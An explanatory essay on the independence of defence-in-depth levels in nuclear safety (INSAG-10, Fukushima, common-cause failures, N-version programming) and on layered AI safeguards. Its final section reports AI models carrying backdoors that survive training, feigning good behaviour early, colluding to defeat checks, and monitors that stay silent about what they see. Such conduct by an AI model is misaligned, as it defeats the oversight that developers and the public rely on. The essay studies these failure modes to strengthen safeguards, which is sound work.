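# Independence of the levels of defence in depth: the INSAG-10 principle in nuclear safety and in arguments about AI safeguards

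## The five levels of defence and what their independence means

Defence in depth is protection by several successive levels, each meant to act if the one before it fails. Nuclear engineers took the idea from military planning and built reactor safety around it, and people who argue for layered safeguards on AI systems have since borrowed it. Several levels protect better than one only if a single fault or event does not disable them all, so nuclear guidance is that the levels should be independent of one another.

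The usual reference for this demand is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. The report is known by its series number, INSAG-10, after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), the expert panel that wrote it for the agency's Director General. INSAG's advice is not binding, and its opinions are not necessarily those of the agency or its members. Each state is responsible for the safety of its own plants. Even the IAEA's formal safety standards do not legally bind member states, although most have adopted them in their national regulations.

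### From barriers to levels

Reactor designers first relied on physical barriers, one inside another, between the radioactive material and the outside world. INSAG objected that barriers alone included nothing to protect the barriers themselves. Designers therefore added levels of defence, which are sets of equipment and procedures that each have one objective. At first they generally counted three: cautious design with wide margins, control systems that respond when a plant drifts from normal operation, and engineered safety features for the accidents the designers had foreseen.

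Two accidents, and the studies around them, led to two more levels. In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in the United States melted. The accident drew attention to the operators and their control room, and research on severe accidents showed that in most of them a substantial time passes between the first fault and the point at which nobody can save the core. Prepared operators can use that time, so accident management became a level of its own. Designers also began to plan for the complete loss of systems they had duplicated to prevent such a loss, such as the electrical supply. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 drew attention to lasting contamination, emergency planning outside the plant, and the priorities and habits of the organisations that run reactors. INSAG-3 set out the resulting scheme of four barriers and five levels in 1988, and INSAG-10 later elaborated it.

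Defence in depth serves three safety functions: controlling the power, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material. In a water-cooled reactor, the four barriers are typically the solid fuel itself (the fuel matrix), the metal tubes around it (the cladding), the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water (the boundary of the coolant system) and the strong structure around all of these (the containment). The levels of defence protect these barriers and limit the harm if they fail.

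| Level | Objective | One measure that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Vessels and pipes stronger than normal running requires |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Automatic systems that limit reactor power or coolant pressure |
| 3 | Control the accidents foreseen in the design | Emergency injection of water after a coolant pipe breaks |
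| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Filtered vents that relieve pressure inside the containment |
| 5 | Limit the radiological consequences of a significant release | Sheltering, evacuation and controls on food |

INSAG puts prevention first because a plant generally performs worse, and less predictably, once it has left normal conditions. The levels are ordered by increasing severity, but an accident need not pass through each in turn. *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013), a study of new nuclear power plants (NPPs) by WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, notes that the situations at one level do not always result from a failure at the level before. A coolant pipe can break without warning, which puts the event directly at Level 3.

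Barriers and levels are easy to confuse because both stand in sequence between the fuel and the public. A barrier is a physical object that holds radioactive material in, while a level is a set of measures, including instructions and trained people, that protects the barriers. The cladding, for example, is one barrier protected by several levels. Level 1 protects it through the quality of its manufacture, Level 2 by limiting reactor power before the metal overheats, and Level 3 by supplying water after a pipe break. A plant's four barriers are not four separate defences against a loss of cooling, because the same heat can threaten them all in turn. The fuel melts together with its cladding, radioactive material escapes from the coolant system, and the energy released threatens the containment. Level 5 is the exception among the levels because it does not protect a barrier. It consists of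 emergency services acting outside the plant after the barriers have let material out.

### What INSAG asks of the levels

Paragraph 22 of INSAG-10 states the principle. The general objective is that a single equipment or human failure at one level, and even combinations of failures at more than one level, "would not propagate to jeopardize defence in depth at subsequent levels". The independence of the levels is "a key element" in meeting that objective.

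The purpose of independence is therefore to contain a failure, and INSAG wants it contained even when more than one level has already failed. The word "propagate" covers only part of the danger, because it describes one failure causing another. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and at the same time disable the equipment for coping with it. In a separate paragraph, INSAG asks for special precautions against such hazards.

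Under paragraph 23, operators may not justify running without one element of defence by pointing to the others. Every element must normally be available while the plant is at power. If operators could rely on the other levels to make up for a missing one, the plant would in practice run on fewer levels than its safety analysis assumes. INSAG similarly tells designers that accident management at Level 4 "may not be used to excuse design deficiencies at prior levels".

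Independent levels of defence are not possible for some events. The steel pressure vessel holds the core and the water that cools it, and if it burst suddenly, the emergency pumps would have nothing to fill. In paragraph 28, INSAG relies instead on several levels of precaution, such as the choice of materials, periodic inspection, extra safety margins and the siting of the plant. Apart from siting, these lower the chance of a rupture but would help little once it had happened. Designers who exclude a serious event from their accident analysis must instead demonstrate convincingly that the preventive measures are very highly reliable.

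### A two-part test of independence

INSAG-10 contains no definition of independence. WENRA supplied one in 2013, drawing on the IAEA's safety glossary. Systems on different levels are independent if each of them can do its work

- whatever the systems needed on other levels do, whether they operate or fail; and
- despite the effects of the event that it has to deal with, including hazards inside and outside the plant.

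An emergency pump fails the first part if its starting signal comes from the same control system whose fault caused the emergency. It fails the second part if it is needed during a flood but is installed in a basement that the flood fills. The first part covers operation as well as failure because a working system can also interfere with another level, for instance by drawing on water that the other level needs. The second part requires a system to withstand the events it exists to handle, not every conceivable event.

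Designers can meet the test through diversity, physical separation and functional isolation. Diversity means doing the same task in different ways, so that one flaw does not disable them all. Physical separation puts distance or a structure between systems. Functional isolation keeps the behaviour or failure of one circuit from affecting another through an electrical connection or the data they exchange.

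WENRA applied the test only to equipment, not to procedures or administration. That is a large exclusion, since the same operators and managers work across several levels. *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), a guide for regulators from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, advises them to look at human performance at each level as well.

Statistical independence is a different property. Two failures A and B are statistically independent if the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities:

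P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Two failures are statistically independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Suppose that Levels 2 and 3 each fail once in a hundred demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the protection has to work. If their failures are independent, both levels fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if Level 3 fails in one out of ten of the cases that Level 2 has failed to control, both fail together once in 1,000 demands, even though each level on its own still fails once in a hundred.

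Passing WENRA's test is a reason to expect statistical independence but does not guarantee it. Two pumps in separate buildings, with separate power, may have no effect on each other and still fail together more often than they would by chance, because the same crew services both badly. Selection can also undermine statistical independence, since the events that get past Level 2 are the ones it could not handle, and they may be harder for Level 3 to handle than the average event.

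Redundancy means having more units than a task needs, often identical ones, such as four diesel generators where two would do. WENRA lists it as one way to strengthen each level separately, which is distinct from making the levels independent of each other. A spare generator can replace one that randomly fails to start, but it doesn't help if all four contain the same faulty part. INSAG therefore prescribes physical separation to protect against hazards, and diversity or a second system that can perform the same function to protect against errors in design, manufacture and maintenance.

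The IAEA's Fundamental Safety Principles, the top document in its safety standards, describe the "independent effectiveness" of the levels as "a necessary element of defence in depth", as quoted by the NEA. The word "effectiveness" adds a condition, since two useless levels could still be independent of each other. In its 2024 safety guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, the IAEA asks designers to show that each level is reliable enough to control the plant conditions it is meant for without relying on the next level. The NEA judged that the first four levels at Fukushima Daiichi had no independent effectiveness when the tsunami struck in 2011.

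### Shared equipment and the limits of the practicable

No ordinary reactor would pass WENRA's test if it were applied strictly, because some items serve several levels at once. Every level needs confinement as a safety function, and designers use the same containment to provide it at different levels. The pressure vessel, of which a core can have only one, helps remove heat from the fuel at Levels 1 to 4 and also helps keep radioactive material in. WENRA does not think it reasonably practicable to require independence for either the containment or the vessel.

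The independence of emergency power supplies is a matter of degree. WENRA divides Level 3 into accidents that begin with a single event (3a) and accidents in which several things fail together (3b). The emergency supply for 3a may also serve Level 2. For 3b, the regulators require an additional and diverse supply, because a single cause may have disabled all the ordinary emergency generators. That second supply may also serve Level 4, because another on-site supply would probably add little reliability. Designers already separate the cables of redundant systems from one another, and safety cables from other cables. Separating them by level as well may not be reasonably practicable.

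Some of these exceptions are more dangerous than others. If Levels 2 and 3a share a generator, its failure weakens both, but a diverse power supply can still back them up. A containment failure in a severe accident leaves little protection except Level 5.

The IAEA's rule allows some such sharing. Requirement 7 of its design standard SSR-2/1, in the 2016 revision that the IAEA guide reproduces, is that the levels "shall be independent as far as is practicable". Paragraph 4.13A gives the purpose, which is to keep the failure of one level from reducing the effectiveness of others. It also requires that equipment for accidents with melted fuel, in particular, be independent of the ordinary safety systems as far as practicable. In the guide, the agency concedes that full independence "may be difficult to achieve" and asks designers to look for every potential cause of dependence, justify each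 exemption from functional isolation separately, and provide robust independence wherever the simultaneous failure of systems would harm people or the environment. The wording may change, since the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) proposes a full revision of the standard.

How much the word "practicable" excuses depends on who has to prove what. WENRA explains its own similar phrase, "reasonably practicable", by saying that for some of its expectations, a utility should look for safety measures beyond normal good practice and carry them out unless it can show that the effort is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Showing that the costs slightly outweigh the benefits would not be enough.

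Small modular reactors will test how much the qualifier allows. INSAG discusses them in INSAG-28, *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 2024), an addendum to INSAG-10. Some of these reactors are so compact that one system may have to do several jobs, which could reduce independence, and units on the same site may share a control room or a pool. INSAG calls the independence of all levels "a crucial issue" and accepts that it will be a challenge for some designs. The five levels are still the starting point, and designers may vary how they implement a level but should not assume they can leave one out. For designs where the idea of a melting core does not apply, INSAG wants an in-depth analysis and a more fitting definition of Level 4. Level 5 remains in every case, because the analysis of the earlier levels is uncertain and there must be provision for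 the unexpected.

Some of these designs are claimed to make severe core damage about ten times rarer than INSAG-10's target for future plants. INSAG responds that such small probabilities are difficult to validate. Its main quantitative argument for independent levels is based on the same difficulty.

### Why independent levels make reliability observable

INSAG gave the argument in words, in paragraph 60 of INSAG-10, and invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose that the target is one failure in a million demands. Three statistically independent levels that each fail once in a hundred demands meet it:

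1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Engineers can observe a failure rate of one in a hundred. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once n exceeds about 3/p. Some 300 tests without a failure are therefore good evidence that a level fails less than once in a hundred times. At one test a week, they take a little under six years. A single level that had to meet the target alone would need about three million tests without a failure, which would take more than 57,000 years at the same pace.

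INSAG concluded that with several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can take failure rates from experience. With fewer levels, or levels that are not fully independent, components must be more reliable, and the data on their failure rates are "difficult to obtain and highly uncertain".

The targets INSAG endorsed for future plants fit this reasoning. INSAG considered a probability of severe core damage below one in 100,000 per plant per year achievable, but thought much smaller values would be hard to validate. It therefore called improved mitigation an essential complement to prevention, and the target probability for a major release was at least ten times lower than for severe core damage. To meet that target, the remaining defences inside the plant have to hold in at least nine out of ten cases where the core has melted, which is much easier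 to show than a further tenfold reduction in the probability of core damage.

However, testing each level by itself cannot confirm that their failure probabilities can be multiplied. Engineers can estimate how often each level fails from 900 tests, 300 for each level, but to observe how often all three fail on the same occasion they would need the three million demands again. The evidence for statistical independence therefore has to come from the separation, isolation and diversity of the equipment, and from a search for causes that could affect all three levels. INSAG lists common-cause effects, software reliability and some types of human error as difficult to assess by probabilistic methods, and it makes limiting the influence of common-cause effects an essential task of the design.

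## Common-cause failures: how one cause defeats several levels

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more items from a single cause. It is the main reason multiplying the failure probabilities of several levels can greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of a British Airways Boeing 747 that flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean in June 1982. Its four engines stopped one after another, although the aircraft could have flown on any one of them. The industry had considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the cloud.

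If the four engines had failed on one flight for four unrelated reasons, multiplying their separate failure probabilities would have given the right estimate of the chance of losing all four.

In a propagating failure, the failure of one item causes another to fail. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, leaving the crew with almost no control. The failure propagated from the engine to the hydraulics. Considering only the three hydraulic systems, however, it was a common-cause failure, because one explosion cut them all. The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of failure call for different protections. A shield around the engine might have saved the DC-10, but keeping one engine from harming another does not help when volcanic ash stops them all.

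Strictly, a common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the items also fail in the same way. For example, in 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down because its software had produced a number too large to handle, and the identical backup computer did the same within milliseconds. An earthquake that breaks a pipe and cuts a power cable is a common cause without a common mode. Nuclear documents use the terms loosely. INSAG-10 uses "common mode" in one paragraph and "common cause" in others, and the NEA usually writes both together.

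### Where shared causes come from

Fires, floods and earthquakes are the most obvious shared causes, and some of them begin inside the plant. Hackaday's *Fail of the Week* (2018) recounts that during the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, an American nuclear plant, nearly all the instruments failed and the diesel generators were down. The telephones also failed while the control room was using them to direct people who were working valves by hand. Builders had put metal plates under the hand cranks of the built-in extinguisher to prevent accidental use, and had left almost all of them there. The NEA warns that a broken cooling-water intake pipe can also flood a site, and that flooding inside a building can disable the systems meant to protect against floods.

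Shared support systems are a less visible cause. Two pumps in separate buildings may still depend on the same electricity, cooling water or ventilation. In paragraph 68, INSAG treats electrical sources, compressed air and lubricants as safety related, and asks operators to keep them under surveillance.

People can also introduce the same error into several systems. A manufacturer may change a process and supply faulty parts for several levels, or a maintenance crew may repeat one mistake on every unit it services. The NEA also lists counterfeit components, computer chips embedded in individual safety devices, and design tools that generate the code for control systems as possible sources of shared faults. A flaw in such a tool could introduce the same fault into systems that otherwise have nothing in common.

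Operators are a shared cause because they work across several levels. In paragraph 115, INSAG is especially concerned about errors of commission, in which someone does something wrong, such as selecting the wrong control or carrying out a task too early, rather than omitting a step. For example, an operator who wrongly believes the reactor has too much water may switch off an emergency pump that is working properly at Level 3, and will take the same belief into accident management at Level 4. INSAG sees considerable potential for common-cause failures in such errors and names Three Mile Island and Chernobyl among the events that have shown it. Safety analysts find these errors hard to take into account because so many wrong actions are possible.

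### Fukushima Daiichi, level by level

The earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011 did not defeat the Fukushima Daiichi plant by itself. By the NEA's account, the site substantially withstood the shaking, the operating reactors shut down, and cooling began. The earthquake cut all six power lines to the site, but the plant had emergency generators for that event. The tsunami then flooded the site, and the levels of defence failed for related reasons:

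- **Level 1.** Prevention includes designing a plant for the hazards of its site. Fukushima Daiichi had no reliable defences against flooding, and the layout of its equipment made the damage worse.
- **Level 2.** The systems that detect and control abnormal operation need electricity and working instruments. The tsunami disabled nearly all the electrical systems, including some of the direct-current supplies, and the instruments eventually failed.
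- **Level 3.** Emergency cooling needs power and somewhere to send the heat. The tsunami left only one emergency source of alternating current and in effect cut off access to the heat sink.
- **Level 4.** Accident managers had to work with little power and, in the end, without reliable readings from the reactors.
- **Level 5.** The earthquake and tsunami also damaged infrastructure and facilities intended for the emergency response outside the plant.

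The NEA found that the first four levels had no independent effectiveness in the original design, and that later safety reviews had not corrected the weakness. The president of a 2013 conference drew particular attention to the instruments (IAEA, *International Conference on Topical Issues in Nuclear Installation Safety*, 2014). Losing all of them makes a severe accident extremely difficult to manage.

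Level 5 was weakened but still provided much of its intended protection. The NEA reported no discernible health effects from the radioactive releases and credited effective countermeasures in Japan. But the evacuation itself harmed people, including hospital patients who did not receive enough care after they were moved.

The sequence also shows that independence is always relative to a cause. The emergency generators were independent of the power lines during the earthquake, but the generators, the heat sink and the instruments were all exposed to the same flood.

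### The beta factor

Engineers often describe the effect of a shared cause with a single number. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables all its counterparts too. If each of n identical units fails with probability p when it is needed, the probability P that all of them fail is approximately

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that a shared cause disables all n units at once. The second is the probability that all n units fail from separate causes.

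If p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, each unit fails once in a hundred demands, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. For two units, the shared-cause term is 0.001 and the independent term is 0.009², or 0.000081. The probability that both fail together is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 expected if their failures were independent. A third unit lowers the probability of all units failing together only to about 0.0010, compared with 0.000001 under independence. Adding more units cannot bring it below βp, but halving β would reduce the figure for two units to about 0.0006.

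The formula is for identical units that do the same job, such as the pumps of a single level. One value of β would be too crude for levels with different equipment, but a similar limit applies to them. They must all fail together at least as often as any cause that disables them all occurs. In the earlier example, the three independent levels fail together once in a million demands. If one demand in 100,000 also brings a flood that disables all three, they fail together about eleven times in a million.

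Engineers estimate β mainly from operating records, often pooled from many plants, by counting the failures whose cause also disabled the other units. Such failures are rare, so engineers usually must also judge how well a particular design separates its units. A good record at one site may be weak evidence about a site with a different layout. Once engineers have removed the cause of a failure, the old records no longer describe the current plant.

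These difficulties help explain why INSAG, in paragraph 61, lists common-cause effects among the things that are hard to quantify. Software is on the same list and has a further difficulty. A program fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out like a pump, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs arrive. If identical copies receive the same such input, they all fail, so β is in effect 1. Butler and Finelli went further than INSAG in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that experiments at that level of reliability cannot show that separately written programs fail independently.

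### Matching the remedy to the cause

Designers cannot measure common causes well, so they try to limit them. Besides separation and diversity, INSAG prescribes automating the Level 3 safety systems to make them less vulnerable to operator error (paragraph 42). The NEA adds functional isolation between levels, but each of these measures leaves some common causes unaddressed.

| Cause of joint failure | Remedy | What can still defeat it |
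|---|---|---|
| Fire, flood or earthquake | Physical separation and protective structures | A hazard larger than the designers assumed |
| Loss of a shared supply | A separate, diverse supply | A hazard that reaches both supplies |
| Error in design, manufacture or maintenance | Diversity, or another system able to do the same job | A mistake that separate teams both make |
| One system's failure spreading to another | Functional isolation | A cause outside both systems |
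| Wrong action by an operator | Automation early in an accident | A wrong decision later on |

A remedy does little against a cause it was not meant for. Two identical pumps in separate buildings still share every design flaw, and a flood can disable two pumps of different makes if they are in the same basement. Some countries have also applied diversity to people by having a safety engineer work in parallel with the operating staff during abnormal events, so that one person's misreading of the plant does not necessarily mislead everyone else.

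### Diversity and the 27 programs

Diversity has to do more than the other remedies, because it must protect against mistakes that nobody has found. Software offers a good test of it. In N-version programming, separate people write several programs from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority answer. Advocates assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

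Knight and Leveson tested this statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and checked the results against a reference program that had been through several million tests.

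Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

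Collusion is an unlikely explanation, since the common faults they first analysed involved programs from both universities. The students seem to have made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers.

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the experiment's casual programming process, its use of classroom programmers, its small problem and its lack of sufficient testing. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

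Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had also used students, and that their own programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They added that the critics' latest study didn't test independence because it counted identical faults, and programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. Their best evidence was a later experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the one the critics recommended and also contradicted independence. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that minor changes in the development environment would probably do little to reduce the faults that make programs fail together.

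Diversity still helps, even when failures are not independent. In the 1986 experiment a single program failed with an average probability of 0.0007, and a group of three, voting by majority, with an average probability of 0.00004, which is about 17 times better. If failures had been independent at the average rate, the figure for three programs would have been 3 × 0.0007², or about 0.0000015, an improvement of several hundred times. Designers who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications. How much diversity helps has become a practical question again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many of them.

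### When more protection makes things worse

The arithmetic so far assumes that an extra unit does no harm. The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He gave three reasons why added redundancy can backfire. It can introduce a new common-mode failure, for example if an additional guard is secretly working with the attackers. It can lead people to shirk because each relies on the others to do the job. And people who feel better protected may overcompensate by taking greater risks.

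Equipment can bring the first of these problems too. A mechanism has to detect that a unit has failed and switch to the spare, and a fault in that mechanism can make both units useless. Downer points out that duplicating the mechanism would only create the need for another one to supervise the pair. An added safety feature can also start an accident. In 1959, designers installed zirconium in the Fermi 1 reactor in the United States to limit the damage if the vessel broke. In 1966 a piece of it came loose and blocked about 97 per cent of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted (Touran, 2022).

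It is less clear how often redundancy does more harm than good. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards are not like independent components but noted that there were no public data on the strength of Sagan's effects. In Sagan's model of shirking, each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn changed the model so that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.95, the force soon became almost fully effective as guards were added. More guards might also allow a rule requiring two people for every critical task, which reduces the danger from a single traitor. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses in a simulation, but a simulation cannot supply the missing data. Sagan's argument therefore justifies checking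 how an extra layer affects the existing ones, but gives little reason to expect that it will make them worse.

Systems with several levels are particularly prone to complacency, because a later level can compensate for a fault before it harms anyone, and the fault may then remain. Downer reports that in 1995 the American aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control for a weakness of this kind. A backup part did so little in normal flight that it could fail unnoticed, leaving the aircraft for long periods one further failure from disaster.

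INSAG itself warned in paragraph 80 that operators must trace incidents to their root causes, however many levels protect the plant, so that they can catch developing faults early. INSAG considered it particularly important to identify incidents that could affect more than one level, even if the defences had held.

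## The argument for layered AI safeguards and its assumption of independence

AI developers have no single safeguard they can rely on, so they combine several. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, in training, testing or use. Defence in depth has become the prevailing framework for such combinations, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The argument for it has three premises:

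1. No single safeguard is reliable enough.
2. Developers can use several safeguards together.
3. The safeguards will rarely all fail on the same occasion.

If all three are true, the combination is much safer than any one safeguard.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that attackers with ten attempts could get past the safeguards of recent major models about half the time. Dung and Mai (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that safeguards must also be extremely reliable where the possible harm is catastrophic. They cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when it appears in the prompt. That experiment also counts against the third premise,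 because all three methods failed on the same flaw.

The second premise is true of only some safeguards. A developer can add a filter to a finished model, but some proposed techniques require a different kind of training from the start.

The third premise restates the INSAG-10 principle that a failure at one level should leave the next intact. Like INSAG's case for several moderately reliable levels, the argument for layered AI safeguards depends on multiplying failure probabilities, or something close to it. But INSAG presents independence as a requirement that designers must work to meet, while advocates of layered AI safeguards often assume their safeguards are independent.

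### What the advocates say about independence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg applied defence in depth to human extinction in 2020, before the AI companies took up the term. They distinguished three layers: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. They concluded that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three. They also discussed risk factors that weaken the layers but don't themselves threaten extinction. A war that weakened all three layers at once would be what nuclear engineers call a common cause.

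Among the AI companies, OpenAI refers most directly to the nuclear industry. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* names nuclear power, aerospace and autonomous vehicles among the fields whose layered approaches the company draws on. The aim is to stack defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". The statement mentions neither INSAG-10 nor any condition of independence, although it describes each safeguard as having "unique strengths and gaps". Without independence, this aim is weak because one cause can defeat every defence, as when a single ash cloud stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747.

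OpenAI also describes its method as safety through redundancy, but in nuclear practice redundancy does not protect against a shared design error. The company tests its safeguards both individually and end to end. End-to-end tests can reveal fairly common joint failures, but not the rare ones that matter most for catastrophic harm. OpenAI has separately reported rebuilding a safety system for long-running models around defence in depth.

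Other advocates use the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice of cheese and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, cite Reason when they set out Google DeepMind's plans for detecting misuse. They list four kinds of detector: small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, language models trained to recognise harmful requests, general language models prompted to do so, and human reviewers. They argue that developers should combine these detectors because their failure modes are "somewhat decorrelated". This is a cautious version of the third premise, and they add that research has not yet quantified the benefit of combining techniques.

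Their plan for misaligned models, which knowingly act against their developers' intentions, comes closer to INSAG's principle. The first line of defence is to train the model to pursue the intended goals. The second is monitoring and restricted access, designed as if the first had failed and the model were an untrusted insider. This resembles the first part of WENRA's test, under which a system must work whatever the systems on other levels do. Shah and colleagues also note that the two lines could fail together, because monitors that are AI systems may be misaligned too and choose not to report what they see. For testing, they recommend separating the people who attack the safeguards from those who build them, "to reduce the risk of shared blind spots".

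*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, states the condition most clearly, describing defence in depth as "layers of independent safeguards". It illustrates the idea with a Swiss cheese diagram and the example of infection control, in which vaccines, masks and hand-washing together protect better than any of them alone. Even these measures may not be independent, since a person who distrusts medical advice may refuse both the vaccine and the mask.

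The wording has varied between editions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already recommended "multiple independent and overlapping layers". In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues left out "independent" and wrote that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed. The editions that include the word recommend independent layers but do not report that existing safeguards are independent.

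Dung and Mai also count Neel Nanda among the advocates. Nanda, who researches interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), argued in 2025 that it is best seen as one layer in a comprehensive strategy. Such a layer can be useful even if it is no more accurate than tests of the model's behaviour, as long as its errors occur in different cases.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) says that independence "must be investigated rather than inferred from the number of checks". *Towards Safe World Models* (October 2026), a survey of systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or component does not defeat every layer.

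### Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten

Dung and Mai examined the third premise and knew of no earlier study devoted to it. They illustrated its importance with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten techniques fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten techniques fail whenever one does, the probability is still 0.1 and nine of the techniques add no protection.

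Between these extremes, even a weak common cause dominates the result. Suppose that one in twenty of each technique's failures comes from a cause that defeats all ten, which is a beta factor of 0.05. The probability of joint failure is then

0.05 × 0.1 + (0.95 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.005

This is fifty million times the figure for independent failures and five times the 0.001 probability that three independent techniques would all fail. The probability that all ten techniques fail would stay within a factor of two of one in ten billion only if shared causes accounted for no more than about one failure in a billion. The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, and Dung and Mai offer no estimate of their own.

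They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the existing ones, even if it fails more often than the alternatives. Suppose the existing technique fails 10% of the time. If a second technique fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, then both fail together 5% of the time. If the second technique instead fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, then both fail together 2% of the time.

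### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

To find out how much the techniques overlap, Dung and Mai chose seven that aim to make AI systems safe through their training or design:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people judge a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): an AI system makes those judgements, following rules that people have written.
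- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system, in the hope that the system will do better than its supervisor.
- AI debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them to change its behaviour.
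- Scientist AI: a proposed system would explain observations and answer questions, but would not pursue goals in the world.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, trains them on the combined result, and repeats the process.

A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Dung and Mai looked for general ones that very different techniques might share:

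- Safety tax: developers are unable or unwilling to bear the cost of the technique, which is often a loss of performance.
- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- Early deception: systems begin to feign good behaviour early in their development.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate to defeat the check.
- Emergent misalignment: further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
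- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a system behaves well in training but not in unfamiliar situations.

In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to the condition, and a question mark means they found the case unclear.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
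|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

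RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical rows. RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because its feedback comes from people. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap largely to all three relying on the standard way of training language models, in which a model first learns from a large body of text and developers then adjust it with examples and feedback. They conclude that relying only on these techniques carries high risk.

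Six of the seven techniques depend on alignment training generalising safely, the most widely shared weakness in the table. Scientist AI is the exception because its designers hope to avoid giving the system goals. It has only one definite weakness in the table and iterated amplification has two, but both techniques have a high safety tax. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept this tax, and suggest that publicly funded programmes might.

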